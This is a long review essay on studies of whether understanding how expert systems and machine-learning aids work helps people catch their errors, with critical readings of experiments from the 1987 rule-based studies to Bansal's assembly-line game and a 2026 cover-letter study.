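In the 1987 experiments, neither the person nor the system could do the task alone. The person needed the system's data, so the main ways to fail were to leave out a fact the system needed or to misunderstand what it had found. Avoiding these failures takes coordination. A doctor using a program that predicts readmissions has a different job, because the program produces a complete forecast and the doctor could decide without it. The doctor has to notice the patients for whom the forecast is wrong.

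Forced cooperation also makes complementary performance nearly automatic. If neither party can solve the problem alone, any solution they reach together beats both.

The two skills overlap in one case, when an expert system reaches a wrong conclusion because it lacks a fact. A user who has that fact and knows where it belongs in the network can see that the conclusion is doubtful. But the system can also be wrong because one of its rules is wrong, and knowing how rules combine doesn't help a user detect that.

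People who must combine their knowledge also seem to benefit from seeing how the other person thinks. *Cognitive Engineering of Advanced Information Technology for Air Force Systems Design* (Andriole and Adelman, 1989) describes laboratory studies in which researchers trained two people to judge by different clues. One might learn to rely on clue A and ignore clue B, while the other learned the reverse. The pair then judged together on a task where both clues counted equally. Pairs who saw each other's method set out in pictures and text understood each other better, and made better decisions, than pairs who talked and learned the outcomes. Talking works badly partly because people have little insight into how they make their own judgments. A rule-based system has an advantage over a human partner here because its designers can display its rules exactly.

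Lehner and colleagues nevertheless cited the 1987 result as evidence on the other skill, telling good advice from bad. In their first example, with the same aid and user, the user again gets only 40% of cases right after rejecting advice, and accepts half the advice without being able to tell which half is right. Joint accuracy is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

so the user would have done better never to look at the advice. A user who accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong reaches 66%. Lehner and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is over the user's 60%, but the user could have had 70% by accepting everything. On their assumptions, a user has to judge the advice correctly about 78% of the time before picking and choosing beats always saying yes.

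They called an accurate mental model the "first, and most obvious" way to become this discriminating. An experiment built on forced cooperation can't show whether a diagram of an inference network gets people to 78%, or even closer to it. Their other suggestions don't require the user to understand the system. One is to have the aid flag doubtful cases, such as those with a lot of missing data or those where a small change in the inputs would change the recommendation. Another is to teach people about the biases that make them overconfident. In one of their examples, a user who can predict their own success 70% of the time, and turns to the aid only when they expect to fail, reaches 74% without knowing anything about the aid's weak spots.

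### Eight Air Force specialists

Tolcott and colleagues tested whether an accurate mental model would also help professionals. They recruited eight Air Force specialists with two to twelve years of experience, whose job was to choose targets for air strikes. The scenario was a war in central Europe in which the commander wanted control of the air over one area within three days. A simulated expert system, consisting only of pages in a notebook, had ranked enemy airbases by how worthwhile they were to attack.

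The system ranked enemy bases in seven steps. It estimated how many flights a day each base could launch. For each part of the base, such as its runways, shelters or repair shops, it then estimated what percentage of those flights an attack would prevent. It multiplied the two to get the number of enemy flights prevented, estimated how many friendly flights the attack would take, and divided the first number by the second. It picked the attacks with the highest ratios until they used more than 300 F-16 flights. Finally, it calculated a ratio for each base as a whole and used that as the base's priority.

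All eight specialists had the calculations explained to them, with formulas and a worked example on paper. Four also received a one-page summary of the seven steps. The report calls these four the "good" model group and the rest the "poor" model group, but the "poor" group already knew far more about the system than people in the 1987 experiments who had no lesson. The comparison therefore tested only the effect of adding a summary to the briefing.

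The specialists then had to explain the system's choices. For each of the top three bases on each of three days, they picked from a list the factors that had made it a high priority and ranked its parts by how much each contributed.

| | With the summary | Without the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factors correctly identified | 111 of 172 (65%) | 96 of 172 (56%) |
| Pairs of components correctly ordered | 130 of 220 (59%) | 107 of 220 (49%) |

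Despite the briefing, specialists without the summary did no better than chance on the ranking, since guessing would put about half the pairs in the right order. Tolcott and colleagues had already simplified the exercise after a pilot study showed it was harder than they expected.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The test also counted every answer as separate evidence, although each specialist gave dozens, a problem the researchers acknowledged. Each group had only four people, and their scores overlapped. Out of 43 factors, those with the summary got between 19 and 37 right, and those without it got between 17 and 33. If each person counts as one data point, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in factors about half the time, and a gap as large as the one in pairs about three times in ten.

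The report's abstract nevertheless states that the group with the good model "performed better", and its conclusions rank a good model above displays that suit the user's way of thinking. The specialists had either maps and a data sheet for each base, or large tables covering all the bases at once. Those with tables identified 114 factors and those with maps 93, but those with maps ordered 127 pairs correctly and those with tables 110. These differences are about as large as the ones for the summary, but one favors tables and the other favors maps. The claim that the summary matters more rests on the group with the summary having done better on both measures, among eight people. Tolcott and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they call the results "only suggestive".

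Even a large and reliable difference would not have shown whether teaching specialists how the system works improves their joint results. No specialist in the study chose a target or decided whether to accept the system's list. An answer counted as correct if it matched the system's reasoning, however bad that reasoning was.

### Would knowing the steps have revealed the faults?

Tolcott and colleagues discovered only after scoring the answers that the system's reasoning was bad in one respect. The system gave a high value to attacking aircraft parked in the open whenever a base had just one or two of them. The researchers describe this as "in direct contrast to any reasonable answer".

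They don't trace the cause, but it can be seen in the formulas in their briefing. The number of F-16s needed for an attack depended on the number of targets, but the benefit came from a table of percentages that didn't vary with it. Suppose a standard base has ten aircraft in the open, attacking them takes ten F-16s, and the table lists the attack as preventing 10% of the base's flights. At a base with one aircraft in the open, the attack needs only one F-16 but is still listed as preventing 10% of the flights. It therefore looks about ten times as worthwhile, although it would destroy only one aircraft.

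All eight specialists had these formulas in front of them, and the researchers had written the briefing themselves, so having the information was clearly not enough to reveal the fault. Each step looks sensible on its own, and people can see the fault only if they run the calculation in their heads for a base with almost nothing in the open. The one-page summary made the fault harder to see because it listed the steps for cost and benefit without mentioning that only the cost depended on the number of aircraft. According to Tolcott and colleagues, Neville Moray argued in 1987 that operators carry simplified versions of a system in their heads and that designers should base decision aids on these. A simplified version necessarily omits parts of the system, which in this case included the fault.

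The report gives results with and without the pairs that involve aircraft in the open, so subtraction gives the scores on those pairs. Specialists with the summary put 40 of 80 in the system's order, and those without it put 30 of 80. One person with the summary matched the system's order on 17 of 20. This person may have understood the system well enough to predict its mistake, and scored higher for doing so. Or they may simply have preferred to attack aircraft in the open. Participants tended to make remarks such as "I would always hit unsheltered aircraft", and a specialist with that preference would agree with the system where it was wrong.

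A second oddity was that nearly everyone chose a factor on the list that could never be a correct answer, a relatively high percentage reduction in the enemy's flights. It could never be correct probably because the percentages came from one table for all the bases and so couldn't favour any of them. Specialists with the summary avoided it in 6 of 36 cases, and those without it in 10 of 36. The summary named the percentage reduction as the second step, which may have made it look like a good reason. With so few people the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the summary helped.

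The specialists did object to the system's aims. One said that friendly forces should inflict as much damage as possible, which is different from maximising the ratio of benefits to costs. Others would have attacked command centres at once, because the enemy depended so heavily on orders from above. The specialists typically solved the problem their own way first, saw that the system's answer was different, and wanted to know why. Tolcott and colleagues concluded that a good aid should let users set their own choice next to the recommended one and compare the factors behind each. They also thought that users needed both the experts' numbers and the reasons behind them. This advice is probably the most useful part of the study, because a specialist can't tell from a general account of the seven steps whether a particular disagreement comes from a fact missing from the system, a difference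 in priorities, or a mistake in the formula.

### Pictures and text

Rook and Donnell (1993), in *Human cognition and the expert system interface*, tested the hypotheses that people with a good mental model would perform better and that explanations given as diagrams would work better than explanations in text. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, they built an expert system that diagnosed faults on an imaginary space station and recruited 30 undergraduates with similar backgrounds in mathematics and computing.

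The students began the task with a good model taught through diagrams, a good model taught through text, or a poor model. The system then explained its conclusions either in text that traced its if-then rules or in a diagram of the network, whose nodes the student could open to see the rules behind them. This makes six conditions, with five students in each if the students were divided equally. Rook and Donnell counted how many of the problem's key points each student found, recorded each student's route through the system, and asked about attitudes to it.

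Their abstract reports that users must have a good understanding of the system's reasoning process, which supports the first hypothesis. On the second, it reports only that users must understand the information in the explanations. It includes no scores and no finding that either format worked better. Tolcott and colleagues had also thought that a graphic would usually do better than text, but their summary was a page of text, so they had no evidence either way.

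Separating people's prior knowledge from the explanation they see during the task was an advance, because an explanation full of if-then rules may mean little to someone who doesn't know that the rules form a network. But finding key points in a network mostly requires following the system's reasoning, so the number of key points a student found would not by itself show whether they could recognise a wrong diagnosis.

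### What the user is there to do

Knowing how a system works can improve decisions only if the user can act on that knowledge. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods argued that the usual design of expert systems left users very little to do. In the typical consultation he described, the user starts the program and answers the questions it selects. The program then gives a solution, and the user may ask for a justification before accepting or overriding it. The user's two roles are to fetch data and filter out bad solutions. Woods thought that designers had made the person an interface between the machine and the world.

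Filtering the system's answers is the role in which understanding ought to help, but Woods doubted that people were equipped for it. Someone who has only answered the system's questions hasn't thought about the problem, and has to start from the beginning when something looks wrong. Woods quotes a complaint about circuit-layout software that does the whole job except for five wires. The engineer who has to finish it doesn't know why the program put anything where it did. People who leave the thinking to a machine may also lose the skill they need to check it.

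The user is also responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the advice. Woods feared that users would always reject it, perhaps by finding reasons to call the machine unreliable, or never override it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. In either case, users would not be applying what they know about the system.

Woods admitted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He asked whether users might rely on surface cues ("this output looks funny for this type of problem") or on memories of situations where the machine usually goes wrong. Users could also solve each problem themselves and compare answers. He pointed out that this arrangement is redundant, because both parties do the same job, and that a diverse one might be more reliable. Two years later, Lehner and Zirk found that people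 who understood the system did better when its methods differed from theirs, which suggests that Woods was right to raise the question.

His remedy was to treat the machine's output as evidence for the person to weigh, and to design the machine to help where people go wrong. For example, if people tend to settle on one explanation too early, a machine that helps them consider alternatives may do more good than one that gives its own explanation, which may make things worse.

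*Cognitive Technologies* is an argument about a hypothetical system, and Woods left readers to judge how many real systems resembled it. Roth, Bennett and Woods followed it in 1987 with a study of technicians who used an expert system for troubleshooting. Tolcott and colleagues report the study's conclusion that the user and the machine need a shared frame of reference, so the machine should display its current representation of the problem. This is a different kind of help from a lesson on inference networks. If a technician misreads a gauge and enters the wrong value, the system will take the wrong branch. Knowing in general how the system reasons would not let the technician notice the error, but a display of the data and conclusions the system is currently using might.

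Later evidence on who should control the interaction is mixed. *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* (1993) reports an experiment with operators who had to divide their attention among many cases. The results supported directing operators' attention to where it was most needed. But operators then did worse on less critical but still important cases than when they chose for themselves where to look. So Woods was probably right that control by the machine has a drawback, though the benefits may sometimes outweigh it.

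Vendors had their own reasons not to explain how their systems worked. Woods had heard developers worry that if their program displayed the rules behind each answer, competitors could collect enough of them to build a similar product. Lehner and colleagues added that people trying to get an aid adopted are unlikely to point out its weaknesses.

### How far the evidence goes for rule-based systems

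There is a good case for teaching people how a rule-based system works when they have to supply it with facts or follow its reasoning. The lesson can be short because the system reaches all its conclusions in the same way, so a person who understands one chain of rules can follow the others. Lehner and Zirk's experiments support this most directly, and Rook and Donnell's findings agree. The Air Force study adds almost no statistical evidence. Lehner was an author of two of these three studies, so they are not fully independent.

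The case is much weaker for catching wrong advice. A user who can trace a chain of rules still needs to know enough about the subject to see that one of the rules is false or doesn't apply. A doctor might notice that one of MYCIN's rules is wrong for a patient with a particular condition, while a student who had learned just as much about inference networks would miss it. If this is right, lessons about how a system works should help experts catch errors more than they help beginners. None of the three studies could test this, because Lehner and Zirk's participants were not experts, Rook and Donnell's were undergraduates, and Tolcott and colleagues' were all specialists. Among the eight specialists, years of experience had no visible relation to performance, but only a very strong relation would have shown in so small a group.

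A direct test would need a system that is wrong in a known share of cases, and users who are free to overrule it. The experimenter would teach some users how the system works, tell others only how often it is right, and measure how much good and bad advice each group rejected. Researchers eventually ran experiments much closer to this one, but mostly with machine-learning aids instead of rule-based ones.

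## Can understanding an aid make people rely on it too much?

Teaching people about an aid can make them trust it more than they should. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

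### Looking for a soldier

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how the team set up this kind of task in earlier experiments. Each student saw about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained a soldier, who was sometimes hard to see. The researchers told the students that the aid was a program that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The aid displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. In one experiment it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

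Students expected this aid to be very accurate. In another early experiment, the researchers warned students that the help they were about to get would not be perfect and asked how many mistakes to expect over 200 slides. Students predicted 14 mistakes on average (93% accuracy) if the answers would come from the aid, and 46 if they would come from an earlier participant. Even an aid that is right 90% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 200, so it would have fallen short of their expectations. This may be why students in the 2003 studies lost trust in reliable aids.

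Such distrust can cost people money. In some of the early experiments, students made their own decision on each slide before they saw the aid's answer. Afterwards they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Of those who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Distrust was only part of the reason. In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to earn a reward by their own work.

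An explanation that restores trust helps people who are rejecting a very good aid, but it harms people who have a poor one. The earlier formula for joint accuracy shows this, with *p* for the aid's accuracy and *r* and *c* for the shares of right and wrong advice that the person rejects. Suppose an explanation makes people less suspicious in general, so that *r* and *c* both shrink to a fraction *k* of what they were. On a yes-or-no question, joint accuracy is then

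*p* + *k*[(1 − *p*)*c* − *pr*]

As *k* gets smaller, this approaches *p*, the accuracy of the aid alone. Trusting all of the aid's advice more, whether right or wrong, therefore helps people who were less accurate with the aid than the aid is alone, and hurts people who were more accurate. For example, students might reject 30% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice until an explanation halves both rates. Their correct decisions on 200 slides would then rise from 138 to 159 if the aid is right on 90% of the slides, but fall from 132 to 126 if it is right on 60%.

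In their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people compare how reliable an aid seems with how reliable they think they are. Explaining the aid's errors can tip that comparison in its favor without making it more accurate. A student who learns that the program can mistake a shadow for a man may excuse a false alarm that might otherwise have looked like a sign of a broken machine. But the student can hardly use this fact to catch the next false alarm, because three-quarters of a second is too short to study the shadows.

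Telling users how well an aid has performed is a safer way to restore trust than explaining why it makes mistakes, because only a good aid has a good record, but even a bad one can have a plausible reason for its mistakes. According to the 2001 report, students were less likely to reject a superior aid when the researchers told them in several ways that it performed better.

Knowing a machine's reasoning doesn't always make people trust it, however. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study in which people watched several soldier-robot teams. The robot occasionally misinterpreted the situation and did the wrong thing. It always reported its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also reported the logic behind its decisions. The robot's reliability determined how much people trusted it,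 and explaining its logic did not make up for its errors. This doesn't directly contradict the 2003 result, since the robot gave reasons for acting and the students heard reasons for failing, but it does suggest that an explanation has to account for errors in some way before people will forgive them.

### Adjusting a music recommender

A more favourable case for teaching people how a machine-learning system works comes from a system that people steer instead of one they check. For *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) built an internet radio service, AuPair, that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Listeners started a station by naming an artist. They could adjust it by rating a song, saying that a song was too mellow, or adding a guideline such as a strong preference for garage rock. Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used the service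 as they pleased for five days.

Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair, and thirty of them had a further 15 minutes on how it chose songs. The extra session covered which features of the sound AuPair measured, where it got its descriptions of artists (sources such as music charts and Facebook pages), and how it used tf-idf, a common measure of word importance, to judge which artists were similar. Roughly, tf-idf gives a word more weight if it appears often in descriptions of one artist but rarely in descriptions of others. A listener who understands this will ask for "Merseybeat" instead of "oldies", because the rarer term guides the program's choices more effectively.

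Kulesza and colleagues tested everyone's understanding with six questions, each of which gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four actions to choose from. People who had the extra lesson did better on the first day and were still ahead on the fifth. The others showed no significant improvement after five days of use, but their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the 5.3 of those who had the lesson. So people can also become too confident in their understanding of a system simply by using it.

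The lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with the playlists (*p* = 0.13 for the difference between the two groups), and satisfaction had no clear relation to how well people understood the system at the end. People whose quiz scores rose most over the five days were somewhat more satisfied, but this improvement accounted for only 6% of the variation in satisfaction and the relationship just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). They were also more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues argue that better understanding made the adjustments more effective, but it could equally be that people who were enjoying the station paid more attention to what their adjustments did.

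The lesson may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Of the 30 people who had it, 22 became more confident that they could handle an unfamiliar program, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't have it. Kulesza and colleagues found that 22 out of 30 was significantly more than half, but a direct comparison of the two groups gives a *p* of about 0.06. Self-confidence is also different from trust in the machine, and in the soldier experiments, self-confident people tended to ignore the aid.

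Even a large gain in satisfaction would be weak evidence about decision aids, because listeners in the AuPair study could tell immediately, from their own taste, when the program had picked a bad song. They only had to learn what to do about it, and a lesson on how the program uses words can teach that, much as Lehner and Zirk's lesson taught people which facts an expert system needed. By contrast, a student looking for a soldier in a slide doesn't know whether the aid is right about that slide.

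### Cover letters with planted mistakes

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, ran an experiment in which people did have to check the machine's work. Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter for a customer service job with an assistant that offered to continue their text. People who understood how the assistant worked let more mistakes through, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

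Participants typed in an editor and pressed Tab when they wanted help. The assistant, a modified version of the open-source program CoAuthor, then showed up to five possible continuations, and the participant could insert one or ignore them all. Participants could also type instructions in a separate box, such as to use positive language. A language model, a program that produces likely continuations of a text, wrote the suggestions. Rismani and colleagues then had the same model rewrite two of every five suggestions so that each of the two contained exactly one spelling or grammar mistake, such as a verb that didn't agree with its subject or a malapropism (a wrong word that sounds like the right one).

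The researchers wanted people who didn't already have firm ideas about such assistants. Of 295 people who applied, 72 had experience with cover letters, used English daily and knew little about AI writing tools. The 48 who took part worked in the laboratory, where they couldn't use other software. They had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked, to write roughly 300 words about themselves.

Before writing, half of the participants watched a video of about 4 minutes on how to use the assistant. The others watched a video of about 9 minutes that included the same material and added an explanation of how the assistant worked. This explanation covered the language model, the filtering of suggestions before they appear, and how the text on the page and the typed instructions change what the model produces, with examples.

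The longer video did improve people's understanding. In that group, 79% knew that the assistant filters its suggestions, compared with 21% of those who saw the short video. Similarly, 67% correctly said that the editor and the instruction box used the same language model, compared with 25% of the short-video group.

But the long-video group's finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues counted them with Grammarly, a commercial proofreading program. The short-video group's letters had 0.016 errors per word, or about five in a 300-word letter. The long-video group's rate was 0.67 standard deviations higher, a moderate to large effect. If that group's letters varied about as much as the others, they averaged about seven errors in a letter of that length.

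| | Short video (use only) | Long video (use and workings) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Faulty share of accepted suggestions | 15% | 23% |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of the letter that the person typed | 61% | 58% |
| "CoAuthor was easy to use" (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| "The suggestions were error-free" (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 2.1 |

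The long-video group accepted significantly more faulty suggestions per word (*p* = 0.015). The difference in the faulty share of accepted suggestions was less certain (*p* = 0.084). Both groups were clearly avoiding faulty suggestions, because these made up 40% of the suggestions offered but a smaller share of those accepted. As a rough estimate from the averages, people in the short-video group were a quarter as likely to accept a faulty suggestion as a clean one, and people in the long-video group were a little under half as likely.

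Otherwise, the groups asked for help about equally often, accepted and edited similar amounts, and gave similar numbers of instructions, although the long-video group's instructions were sometimes more detailed. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant differences either. So there is no sign that the people who understood the assistant better gave up correct grammar to get better content.

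### How much weight the result can bear

The result for the finished letters came from a planned comparison, which makes it more credible. However, Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is not meant to confirm a difference in the direction opposite to the prediction. A two-sided test on their figures gives a *p* of about 0.025, so the difference remains significant. But with 24 people in each group, its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 standard deviations, a negligible difference, to about 1.25, a very large one.

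A pilot study with eight people had the opposite result. Of the suggestions people accepted, 22% were faulty after the short description and 11% after the long one. Eight people are too few to outweigh the result from 48, but the reversal shows how much these percentages can vary in small groups.

A bigger worry is that, by chance, 67% of the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the long-video group. Rismani and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but a chance imbalance can still distort the comparison if native language affects the outcome. When they took native language into account, the video no longer had a significant effect on the number of faulty suggestions accepted per word (*p* = 0.073) or on the faulty share (*p* = 0.13). Native language had no significant effect of its own either, so the analysis mainly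 shows that 48 people are too few to tell what caused the difference.

They report no such adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where language might matter even more. The short-video group accepted fewer than two faulty suggestions per 300 words, each with one planted mistake, while Grammarly found about five problems. Even if nobody corrected the planted mistakes, most of the problems must have come from elsewhere, such as people's own sentences. The groups differed by roughly two problems per letter, and the long-video group accepted about one and a half more faulty suggestions. If people left the planted mistakes in, those could explain most of the difference, but weaker English could also explain part of it.

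Rismani and colleagues' analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. They ran it to understand the errors in the letters, and they did not correct for testing several measures. The long-video group also watched five more minutes of instruction before starting, and five of its 24 members then gave the wrong answer to a simple question about whether the assistant used AI at all. The researchers suspect that these five misread the question, perhaps partly because the video was so long. If people in this group were already reading carelessly, they may have read the suggestions carelessly too, regardless of what they had learned.

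The language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, is also several generations old. Its age matters less because the researchers planted the mistakes. But people who use a current assistant rarely need to look for a verb in the wrong form, and are more likely to need to spot a well-written sentence that claims a qualification they don't have.

### Unearned confidence or the wrong lesson?

If the effect is real, understanding the assistant may have made people more confident in it than they should have been. Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest this, proposing that people took the technical description as a sign of competence. Some of the interviews fit this explanation. A participant who had seen only the short video said, "I need to know where it is getting the information from", while one who had seen the long video felt able to use the suggestions or "dismiss them if they are bad". The higher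 rating for ease of use also fits, but does not pass the stricter threshold the researchers set for that group of questions.

The study offers little direct evidence of this confidence, though. The questionnaire had no question about trust. The closest item was a statement that the suggestions were error-free, and both groups strongly disagreed, with no significant difference between them. The long-video group also didn't accept significantly more suggestions overall, which greater trust in the assistant might have led them to do. The claim that understanding raises trust whether or not the aid deserves it therefore rests mainly on the 2003 studies.

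Another explanation is that the lesson covered the wrong things. A description of how a language model continues a text would not lead anyone to expect bad grammar in two out of five suggestions. The video also left out the step that produced the mistakes, much as the summary that Tolcott and colleagues gave to Air Force specialists left out the fault in their system's formula. The video may even have misled viewers. Someone who hears that the assistant filters its suggestions could reasonably suppose that it removes the bad ones, but the filter removed only duplicates and blocked content.

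Research on cars gives this explanation some support. Rismani and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Understanding that logic probably helps a driver a good deal in predicting when the system will fail, but understanding how a writing assistant works is almost no help in predicting mistakes that a researcher has planted.

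This explanation is doubtful because nobody needed a lesson to recognise these mistakes. Anyone who reads English well can see that a verb is wrong, and all the participants noticed errors in the suggestions. A better lesson could have warned people to look harder, but it could not have done much to help them recognise the errors. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether understanding an aid helps people detect its errors, but a better test of whether understanding makes them less watchful, and the result suggests that it does.

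In the 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues told students why the aid might err, but the students still relied on it too much when it was poor. This also makes it hard to argue that just any lesson about errors would have been enough to prevent over-reliance. If the lesson's content was the problem, people need to know how common the errors are or which cases they affect, not only why they happen. This seems plausible, because a reason alone doesn't tell people how much to trust the aid or when to reject its advice.

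Rismani and colleagues mention the more charitable possibility that people saved effort by ignoring small mistakes. That would be reasonable in a casual message, but less so in a cover letter. It also doesn't explain why people who watched the longer video would save more effort than the others, unless the video tired them or made them think checking was less necessary.

If understanding itself makes people more confident, general lessons on machine learning carry the same risk of over-reliance, and teachers would have to counteract it. A few extra minutes on the assistant's errors might be enough if the problem was what the video left out.

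### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

A new version of the cover-letter study could plant bad grammar in some suggestions, as before, and invented facts in others, such as a degree the applicant doesn't have. A language model writes what cover letters usually contain and has no information about the applicant beyond what is on the page, so a lesson on how these models work gives people a reason to expect invented facts but not bad grammar.

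One group would watch the video on how the assistant works, and another would watch an irrelevant video of the same length, such as one on the history of word processors. If understanding makes people overconfident, the first group should miss more invented facts and more grammar errors than the second. If the original video taught the wrong thing, the first group should catch more of the invented facts than the second and about as many of the grammar errors.

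Two more groups would see the same videos with an added minute on how many of the assistant's suggestions contain mistakes, and what kind. The experimenters would trim the rest so that all four videos were equally long. If people who learn both how the assistant works and how often it fails still miss more mistakes than people who learn only how often it fails, then understanding the mechanism makes people miss mistakes even when they have been warned. If the two groups do equally well, the problem was probably the lack of a warning.

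Before people start writing, the experimenters should also ask them how much they trust the assistant. Half of each group could use an assistant that gets one suggestion in ten wrong, and the other half one that gets four in ten wrong. If the lesson on how the assistant works raises trust equally in both halves, it is raising trust however good the assistant is, as the explanation in the soldier studies did. Each group should have the same share of native speakers, to rule out the problem with language.

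Such a study would need many more people than the 24 Rismani and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.67 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 35 people in each group. To detect a difference half that size, they need about 140 in each.

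## Which patterns of error can people learn from experience?

People who use an aid every day and see how its advice turns out may learn when it is wrong without being taught how it works. Some patterns of error are much easier to learn this way than others. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this difference with a computer game whose players knew nothing about how the aid worked and could do well only by discovering when it failed.

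### Describing an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues treat an aid as a function *h* that takes a case *x* and returns advice *h*(*x*). The error boundary is another function, *f*, which returns "true" if the advice is right and "false" if it is wrong:

*f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false}

The user's mental model, *m*, makes the same judgment from *x*′, the features of the case that the user can see:

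*m*: *x*′ → {true, false}

These features may differ from the ones the aid uses, just as what a doctor knows about a patient differs from what is in the record. Wherever *m* and *f* disagree, the user will either follow bad advice or reject good advice.

An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. In the game, every rule was a list of feature values joined by "and", or several such lists joined by "or". Logicians call each list a conjunction and each feature value in it a literal. For example, a medical program might be wrong about old patients with high blood pressure and about young patients with low blood pressure. The rule for these errors has two conjunctions of two literals each. If the program were wrong only about the old patients with high blood pressure, its boundary would be more parsimonious.

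A boundary is stochastic if even the best rule fails to separate all the mistakes from all the correct answers. How stochastic it is depends on the chance of an error when a case fits the rule and the chance of an error when it doesn't. For a clean boundary, these are 100% and 0%. The readmission program in the earlier example was wrong about 15 of the 25 patients who lived alone and 5 of the other 75, so its error rates are 60% and 7%.

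Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why real error boundaries are stochastic. Developers often keep a model simple so that it works on new cases, accepting some errors near the line between one answer and the other. The user may also be unable to see a feature that matters, so two patients look identical to the doctor but not to the program. And some outcomes cannot be predicted from any data the developers have. A simpler boundary can also be more stochastic, because a short rule such as "lives alone" may leave out details that would separate the errors better.

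The boundary is harder to find when the task has more visible features. If each feature has two possible values, a conjunction can require either value or ignore the feature, so *n* features allow 3ⁿ − 1 different conjunctions, or 26 for three features and 242 for five. A person who has seen the aid fail a few times therefore has far more explanations to choose from with five features than with three.

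### The assembly line

Players in the game watched objects pass along an assembly line and labeled each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label, which the player could accept or replace by clicking a "compute" button that always gave the right one. The player then immediately learned the result. Accepting Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Computing neither earned nor lost money.

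A program chose at random which objects were defective, so players could not get better at spotting them. To earn money, players had to work out which objects Marvin got wrong and compute the answer only for those. Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

The paper describes one worker's game in detail. Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Early on, the worker accepted a label for a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and started to compute small red circles. But the worker kept accepting labels for small blue circles and lost money on several of them before learning to compute those too. The worker then wrongly accepted another label for a small red circle, and apparently realised only then that colour didn't matter. Every choice after that was the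 best one available. Most of the bad choices came before round 45, about halfway through the game.

The worker's first theory, that Marvin fails on small red circles, was too narrow. A theory that Marvin fails on all small objects would have been too broad. The narrow theory was much more expensive, because the worker lost 16 cents for each small blue circle wrongly accepted but gave up only 4 cents by computing a small square by mistake. A cautious player would therefore start with a broad theory and narrow it down, but this worker started with a narrow theory and lost money at nearly every step of broadening it.

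### Which boundaries people learned

Over the rounds, players' earnings moved closer, on average, to what a player with perfect knowledge of Marvin's errors would have earned. So people can learn from experience alone when an aid is wrong, at least when the pattern is simple and they can see every result.

Players scored higher when one conjunction, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Bansal and colleagues gave players different but equivalent rules, such as "red and square" for one and "blue and circle" for another, so that the results wouldn't depend on one especially noticeable feature.

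One result doesn't fit the advice to make boundaries simple. When the rule was a single conjunction and the number of features was fixed, scores went up as the rule got longer. By the definition of parsimony, a three-literal rule is more complex than a one-literal rule, so it should have been harder to learn. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific. A narrower rule may also cover fewer objects, giving a player who hasn't found it fewer chances to lose 16 cents. Either way, rule length is a poor guide to how well people will do. The evidence supports the narrower advice to keep an aid's errors together in one place.

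Stochastic boundaries produced the largest contrast. In three versions of the game, Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, and got 100%, 85% or 70% of these wrong. In all three, the share of players who made the best choice rose to 100% over time. In a fourth version, where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%.

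The fourth version is the most like a real aid, which usually makes a few mistakes even on the kinds of cases it handles well. If people can't learn a boundary with such exceptions from experience, most of the game's results on clean boundaries have little practical use.

### Did players fail to learn, or decline to bet?

The players in the fourth version had much less to gain from learning. With these payoffs, the acceptance rule says to accept Marvin's label only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Outside the rule, it had an 85% chance. Accepting there earned

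0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

on average, compared with 4 cents in the versions where Marvin was always right outside the rule. A player who had understood Marvin's errors perfectly might reasonably have decided that one cent wasn't worth the risk of losing 16, and pressed "compute" every time.

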